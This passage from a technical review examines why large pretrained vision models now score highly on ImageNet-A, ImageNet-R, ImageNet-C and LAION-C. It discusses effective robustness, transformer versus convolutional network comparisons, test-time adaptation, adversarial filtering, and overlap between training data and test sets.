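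where the fit to many models determines w_x, w_y and b. The models now lie near a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus β. Neither YFCC nor LAION, a larger collection of captioned web images, comes with class labels. Shi and colleagues therefore produced labels automatically by matching captions with ImageNet's class names.

They applied the method to ImageNet-R and three other natural shifts. They left out ImageNet-A because adversarially filtered sets behave differently in this kind of analysis. The table gives effective robustness in points for models trained on LAION:

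| Models | Test | Baseline from ImageNet alone | Baseline from both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models trained by Shi and colleagues | ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| | Average of four shifts | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Downloaded OpenCLIP models | ImageNet-R | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| | Average of four shifts | +22.6 | +1.3 |

Across 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture of the two, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy. Adding the second baseline raised this to 98%.

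Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no advantage in effective robustness over standard classifiers. This is a little too strong for ImageNet-R, where the OpenCLIP models, which were not used to fit the baseline, kept an advantage of 7.5 points. A test set taken from LAION may also contain drawings and toys, in which case accuracy on it already measures part of what ImageNet-R tests.

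The objection is to the explanation of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, not to the accuracy itself. No one can yet apply the correction to the original CLIP, because doing so requires a test set from the model's training data, which OpenAI has kept private.

### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

Researchers also used the benchmarks to compare convolutional networks with vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, passes small filters over an image, so it combines neighbouring pixels first. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, which can combine information from any of the patches, even in the early layers.

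In their paper on ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues tested DeiT, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. DeiT-small scored 19.0% and DeiT-base 28.2%, compared with 2.17% for ResNet-50. Part of the difference may come from training, because DeiT uses Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup alone raised ResNet-50's score to 6.6%.

Some convolutional networks beat some transformers. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, lists ImageNet-A accuracies of 7.25% for the smallest DeiT, a transformer, and 14.59% for Res2Net-50, a convolutional network with redesigned blocks. The 152-layer Res2Net scored 22.4%, higher than DeiT-small.

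Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared the transformer ViT with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and three related sets. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, and then trained on the usual 1,000 classes. ViT-L/16 and BiT-m r101x3 have similar ImageNet accuracy (85.2% and 84.7%), though ViT-L/16 has fewer parameters (305 million against 388 million). On ImageNet-C, ViT had the lower mCE, 45.5 against 58.3, and was consistently ahead on every corruption except contrast. It scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times BiT's score, and also did better on ImageNet-R.

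Their other results suggest that much of this depends on pretraining. A ViT-B/16 trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet scored 8.6% on ImageNet-A and 28.2% on ImageNet-R. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, it scored 21.7% and 41.8%. A smaller ViT without the extra data scored 26.1% on ImageNet-R, compared with 25.3% for a ResNet-50 and 32.7% for an EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network with an added attention component. Paul and Chen acknowledge that training settings also differed. For example, ViT and BiT used different optimisers, and only ViT used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

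Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to remove such differences. They trained two models of similar size, DeiT-S (DeiT-small, 22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (25 million), on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They then varied ResNet-50's optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation to find its best training recipe. They also tried distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs.

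| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, imitating DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 |

Bai and colleagues label the last column mCE, but the figures are probably plain average error rates. The usual mCE for a ResNet-50 is 76.7, while its average error on the corrupted images is about 61%. The comparison here depends on the order of the models.

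A better training recipe closed about a third of ResNet-50's gap with DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and over half of it on ImageNet-C. DeiT-S still did better on both, which Bai and colleagues attributed to its self-attention-like architecture. The ImageNet-C result is more convincing, because ImageNet-A puts any ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

Longer training did not close the gap. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 scored 8.8%. By then DeiT-S was also 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet, so Bai and colleagues thought it fairer to compare it with a ResNet-101, which had about the same ImageNet accuracy and twice as many parameters. The ResNet-101 scored 17.6% on ImageNet-A. They concluded that transformers are "truly much more robust" on out-of-distribution images. DeiT-S led ResNet-101 by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 3 on ImageNet-C, which supports the claim that transformers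 are more robust, but hardly that they are much more robust.

Self-attention may not explain transformers' robustness either. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), a direct reply, added other transformer design features to a ResNet but left out self-attention. The resulting network matched or beat a vision transformer of similar size on robustness. Architecture seems to matter, but the helpful features also work in convolutional networks.

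### Leaderboards and multi-criteria comparisons

*RobustBench* (2020), by Francesco Croce and colleagues, is a public ranking of robust models. It is best known for ranking models by adversarial robustness, which it measures with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Separate leaderboards rank models by robustness to common corruptions, using ImageNet-C and two versions with small images, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

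Experiments by Bai and colleagues show why it is sensible to treat robustness to corrupted images and robustness to adversarial attacks separately. With ordinary training, DeiT-S was clearly better than ResNet-50 on corrupted images. But when the researchers trained both networks adversarially and gave ResNet-50 the same activation function as DeiT-S, both had an accuracy of 35.5% under AutoAttack.

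*VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench's adversarial rankings include only robust models. Without ordinary models for comparison, a reader can't tell how much a defence lowers standard accuracy, so *VanillaBench* adds them.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) treat robustness as one quality among several. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they scored 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and number of parameters. The score for corruption robustness comes from ImageNet-C alone. The score for robustness to other domains comes from five datasets: ImageNet-R and sets of sketches, stylised images, edges and silhouettes. Neither score uses ImageNet-A. They then ranked the models by a combined score, QUBA, whose weights users can change.

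Training on ImageNet-21k instead of the 1,000-class version improved most of the nine qualities, including corruption robustness. Models that learn from images and text together, such as CLIP, scored well on the other domains. Adversarial training also improved the score for other domains but lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

That last result needs careful interpretation because Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy on shifted images by accuracy on clean ones. Like the gap between the two accuracies, this ratio can make a weaker model look more robust. On ImageNet-R, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a ratio of 0.42 and the plain one 0.39, although the plain one is more accurate on both clean and shifted images.

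### Models that adjust to corrupted images

All these comparisons keep the model fixed during the test. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Steffen Schneider and colleagues objected that ImageNet-C therefore understates robustness wherever a model can adapt to the images it receives. For instance, a camera in fog takes many foggy pictures in a row, and a model can learn from them without labels. Researchers call this test-time adaptation.

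Their method changes only batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps internal signals in a standard range. For each channel of the network, it subtracts a mean μ from the signal z and divides by a standard deviation σ:

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Normally the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training images and stay fixed. Suppose they are 10 and 4, and fog shifts the signals to a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2. Normalization then turns an average foggy signal into 1 instead of 0, and the later layers receive values unlike those they were trained on. Schneider and colleagues re-estimate the mean and variance from a batch of test images and combine them with the training values to make the estimate more stable. This requires no labels or retraining.

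*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that updating batch normalization statistics significantly improves robustness to corruptions. It also gives a reason to prefer this to augmentation: training with Gaussian noise helps against that noise but can make a model worse on fog and contrast corruptions.

The objection is right for a camera in steady weather, but weaker for a service that receives single photographs from many users, because one image is a poor guide to the statistics of the next. ImageNet-C is also a convenient test for adaptation because its images are sorted by corruption and severity, so a batch can easily contain just one kind of damage. The method also doesn't work for networks such as BiT, which uses a different form of normalisation with no stored training statistics to replace.

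Research on adaptation still relies on ImageNet-C, as *WISE-ATTA* did in 2026. Scores from such work belong in a separate ranking from fixed models' scores, because an adapting model has used information from the test images that a fixed model never gets.

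## Why do large pretrained models now score so high on them?

When Hendrycks and colleagues released ImageNet-A in 2019, ordinary classifiers got about 2% of it right. The strongest models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images now get almost 90%. *DINOv3* (2025) presents one such model and compares it with several others by linear probing, or fitting a simple classifier to a network's features. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports probe results for a Meta model trained on Facebook and Instagram posts.

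| Model | Test method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | Zero-shot | 77.1% | 88.9% | – |
| ViT-22B (2023) | Linear probe, different settings | 83.8% | 94.3% | – |
| EVA-CLIP (2024) | Linear probe | 81.6% | 85.2% | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | Linear probe | 84.6% | 92.2% | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | Linear probe | 89.0% | 92.2% | 22.7 |
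| DINOv3 (2025) | Linear probe | 86.9% | 91.1% | 19.6 |
| Xray-Visual (2026) | Linear probe | 88.9% | 94.4% | – |

Scores depend a good deal on the test method. In a zero-shot test, an Xray-Visual model with the same architecture scored 95.3% on ImageNet-R but only 68.6% on ImageNet-A, 20 points below the probe result. The last column shows a large improvement over ResNet-50 whether its figures are mCE or average error rates, since ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and an average error rate of about 61.

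People who call a benchmark saturated may mean that strong models score near the ceiling, or that their scores are too close to distinguish. On ImageNet-A, strong models are near the ceiling if human accuracy is about 90%. But SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder still differ by 4.4 points there, and the sampling error for 7,500 images at this accuracy is about ±0.7 points. The two models have the same score on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-C looks the least saturated of the three, because the probe results range from 19.6 to 33.0.

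Li and colleagues nevertheless built LAION-C partly because they considered ImageNet-C saturated. They report that average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays close to or above 60% for the models they tested, a plateau well below 100%. They also report that scores on LAION-C have a standard deviation of about 27 points across nine models pretrained on LAION, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. Much of that spread probably comes from the five severity levels, because the average scores of four LAION-pretrained models in their results (57.3%, 54.8%, 42.3% and 36.4%) have a standard deviation of only about 10 points.

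### A filter aimed at one network

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50, a 2015 design, misclassified. Taori and colleagues compared models' accuracy on ImageNet-A with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs scored near chance on ImageNet-A. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on the ordinary photographs came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

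A simplified example shows how a filter can produce such a bend. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies 89% of 10,000 photographs correctly, and the filter keeps only the 1,100 it gets wrong. A classifier that is right on 92% of the original photographs makes 800 mistakes. If all of these are among the 1,100, it gets the other 300 right and scores 27% on the filtered set, so its lead over ResNet-50 grows from 3 points to 27. A classifier that is right on 88% makes 1,200 mistakes, and if these include all of ResNet-50's, it scores zero. Real classifiers' mistakes don't overlap this completely, but the filter for dragonflies left about 11% of the photographs, and at that rate a small gain on the original pool would be about nine times as large on the filtered set.

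On test sets built without adversarial filtering, Taori and colleagues saw smaller initial drops in accuracy but slower progress. They concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily make a distribution shift harder. They also cited Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning in text. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

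In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that many objects in ImageNet-A's filtered photographs take up little of the picture and that the backgrounds are often cluttered or unusual. To reduce the effect of the background, they used an object detector, which finds regions likely to contain an object and classifies those. A ResNeXt-101 scored 5.9% as an ordinary classifier and 7.4% with larger input images, but 22.3% as part of a detector. With the stronger EfficientNet-B7, the detector raised accuracy from 38.1% to 45.7%. Classifiers still did far worse than people on objects cropped by hand, so the background explains only part of the difficulty.

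In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and cropping it to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, without any change to the network. They then made 324 versions of every image, using 36 sizes and nine positions, and ResNet-50 classified at least one version correctly for 66.7% of ImageNet-A. This measure is lenient, because 324 attempts are enough to guess every one of the 200 classes.

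ResNet-50 solved 46.5% of ImageNet-A with crops from the centre alone, compared with between 21% and 28% with crops from the other positions. On ImageNet-R the centre's advantage was only 2 to 5 points. Taesiri and colleagues therefore warn that a model may improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, although the test is meant to measure how well it recognises unusual objects.

This probably explains some of the early progress better than it explains CLIP's score. Zooming in on the centre helped all the ImageNet-trained models that Taesiri and colleagues tested, but not CLIP. They think CLIP needs some background to recognise an object.

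The ImageNet-Hard benchmark contains images from seven existing test sets that a CLIP model misclassified at all 324 settings. Leading classifiers with the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels scored below 19% on it. Like ImageNet-A, it was built by adversarial filtering, but with CLIP in place of ResNet-50, so rapid gains by later models would be weak evidence of a general improvement in robustness.

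### Similar images in the training data

The images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C were not chosen based on any model's mistakes, so high scores there need another explanation. Models trained on web-scale data may have already seen similar pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images and their hashtags and then trained on ImageNet. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same kind of network without the Instagram pretraining.

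Both sides of the dispute over synthetic and natural shifts cautioned that this model may have seen renditions in training, since Instagram users post plenty of art, which ImageNet's instructions excluded. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for the model without examining its training images. Taori and colleagues asked the researchers who collected the Instagram images for more information to estimate how many of the images were renditions.

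To separate the amount of data from its content, Hendrycks and colleagues also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%. This small gain fits the idea that the renditions on Instagram made the difference, but the comparison is loose because the Instagram collection is about 70 times larger and the two networks differ. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also helped Paul and Chen's ViT-B/16 much more, with a gain of 13.6 points on ImageNet-R.

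Training on a large web collection doesn't always help either. Taori and colleagues found that several ResNets trained on YFCC, a collection of 100 million Flickr images, had effective robustness near or below zero on ImageNet-R. Most of ImageNet-R also comes from Flickr, so training on images from the same website is evidently not enough.

Models can score high without training on captions. *DINOv3* reports that its model, which learns from images alone, comes close to the best models trained with captions. Size alone is not enough for a high score. Web-DINO also learns without captions and has about as many parameters as DINOv3 (7 billion), but it scored 75.6% on ImageNet-R and 71.6% on ImageNet-A, about 15 points lower than DINOv3 on each. The two models differ in both training data and method, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

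Two studies by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and co-authors, from 2023 and 2024, provide more direct evidence of overlap. Li and colleagues cite them as showing that LAION-400M, a version of the LAION collection, overlaps with test sets defined by an image's style, such as ImageNet-R. For ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures for noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Their search does not show how common such pictures are or how much a model learns from them.

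Developers sometimes corrupt the training images themselves. According to Mishra and colleagues, training for Perception Encoder includes random changes in brightness, a technique they also use for Xray-Visual. Brightness is one of the 15 corruptions that ImageNet-C's rules reserve for testing. In a 2021 paper, Xiao Li and co-authors raised the concern that a training set may contain ImageNet-A's test photographs or closely related ones, because the benchmark's images come from public websites.

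Results from Meta's own applications show how easily a model can look robust when the test data resembles its training data. Mishra and colleagues tested how well models match Instagram videos with related advertisements. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100, Xray-Visual scored 67.0 and a Perception Encoder of similar size scored 56.1. They present this as evidence that other leading models break down on real-world out-of-distribution data. But Xray-Visual had trained on billions of Facebook and Instagram posts, so the test data was similar to what it had already seen. Shi and colleagues had raised a similar objection to comparing the effective robustness of models with different training data.

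### LAION-C and unfamiliar distortions

A third possibility is that the newer models really are better at recognising objects under conditions absent from their training data. To test this, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that they thought unlikely to occur even in a web-scale training set. They applied each distortion at five severities to ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. They tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

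They also tested 19 people in a laboratory over 11,400 trials in total. Each person looked at an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy for the best person on each distortion, for the vision model with the best average (EVA-G), and for a ViT-H model before and after fine-tuning on the distortions.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned |
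|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 58.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured lines replace the image | 55.3% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Regions and colour channels shift sideways | 78.7% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become lighter or darker in a checkerboard pattern | 63.4% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
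| Geometric shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover it | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Small patches of other photographs cover it | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Average | | 55.2% | 67.5% | 57.3% | 87.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. EVA-G's 12-point lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three, the best person beat EVA-G and was roughly matched by the best models.

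The lead on covered images may not reflect better recognition of the object. At the highest severity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the models then rely on what remains of the background. They also suggest that some models benefit from masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture. If so, those models were trained on images obscured in much the same way as the ones covered with stickers and shapes.

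Models and people also tend to make mistakes on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. If each is right on 60% of the images, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them by chance. If they agree on 68%, κ is about 0.33. Li and colleagues found values of roughly 0 to 0.4 between models and people, where 1 would mean mistakes on exactly the same images. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a model recognises objects the way people do.

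### Is a harder test further from the training data?

The argument from LAION-C depends on its distortions being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues support this partly with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The μ are the average features of the two sets, and the Σ are their covariances, which describe how the features vary together. With features from a CLIP-trained network, the distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This shows that LAION-C is less like LAION as a whole than ImageNet-C is. It doesn't rule out similar images in LAION, since a few million such images would hardly change the averages of a collection with hundreds of millions.

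They also argue that if the same models do much worse on one test than on another, the harder test is probably further from the training data. This is weaker evidence, because a test can be hard simply because little of the object is visible. Li and colleagues also set the severities so that either people or a ViT-B model would fall to chance at the highest level, so some of the difficulty is a design choice. Unfamiliar images can also be easy to classify. EVA-G classified 97.2% of the checkerboard images correctly, although the checkerboard is as artificial as the mosaic.

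Fine-tuning is a better test of whether a model fails because a distortion removes information or because the distortion is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H model on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions. Its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so those images had contained enough information, but the model had not learned to use it. On the checkerboard, accuracy rose by less than 10 points. Their figures for shapes and stickers are less reliable, because a separate breakdown by severity gives very different average accuracies before fine-tuning, about 12% and 45%.

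Results on LAION-C support the view that models have become better at handling unfamiliar image corruptions. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%, while EVA-G averaged 67.5%. But the results don't show that web-scale data is the reason. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k averaged 47.1%, while one pretrained on LAION averaged 36.4%, although the two have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet (85.5% and 85.4%). They also differ in patch size and training recipe, so this single comparison is only suggestive.

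LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models in a broadly similar order. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. If there are no ties, they order about five out of six pairs of models the same way.

LAION-C's images are synthetic, so it is again unclear whether gains on it carry over to natural changes. Natural photographs would test this more directly, but most test sets come from the same web as the training data, so it is hard to be sure that a web-scale model has not already seen them.
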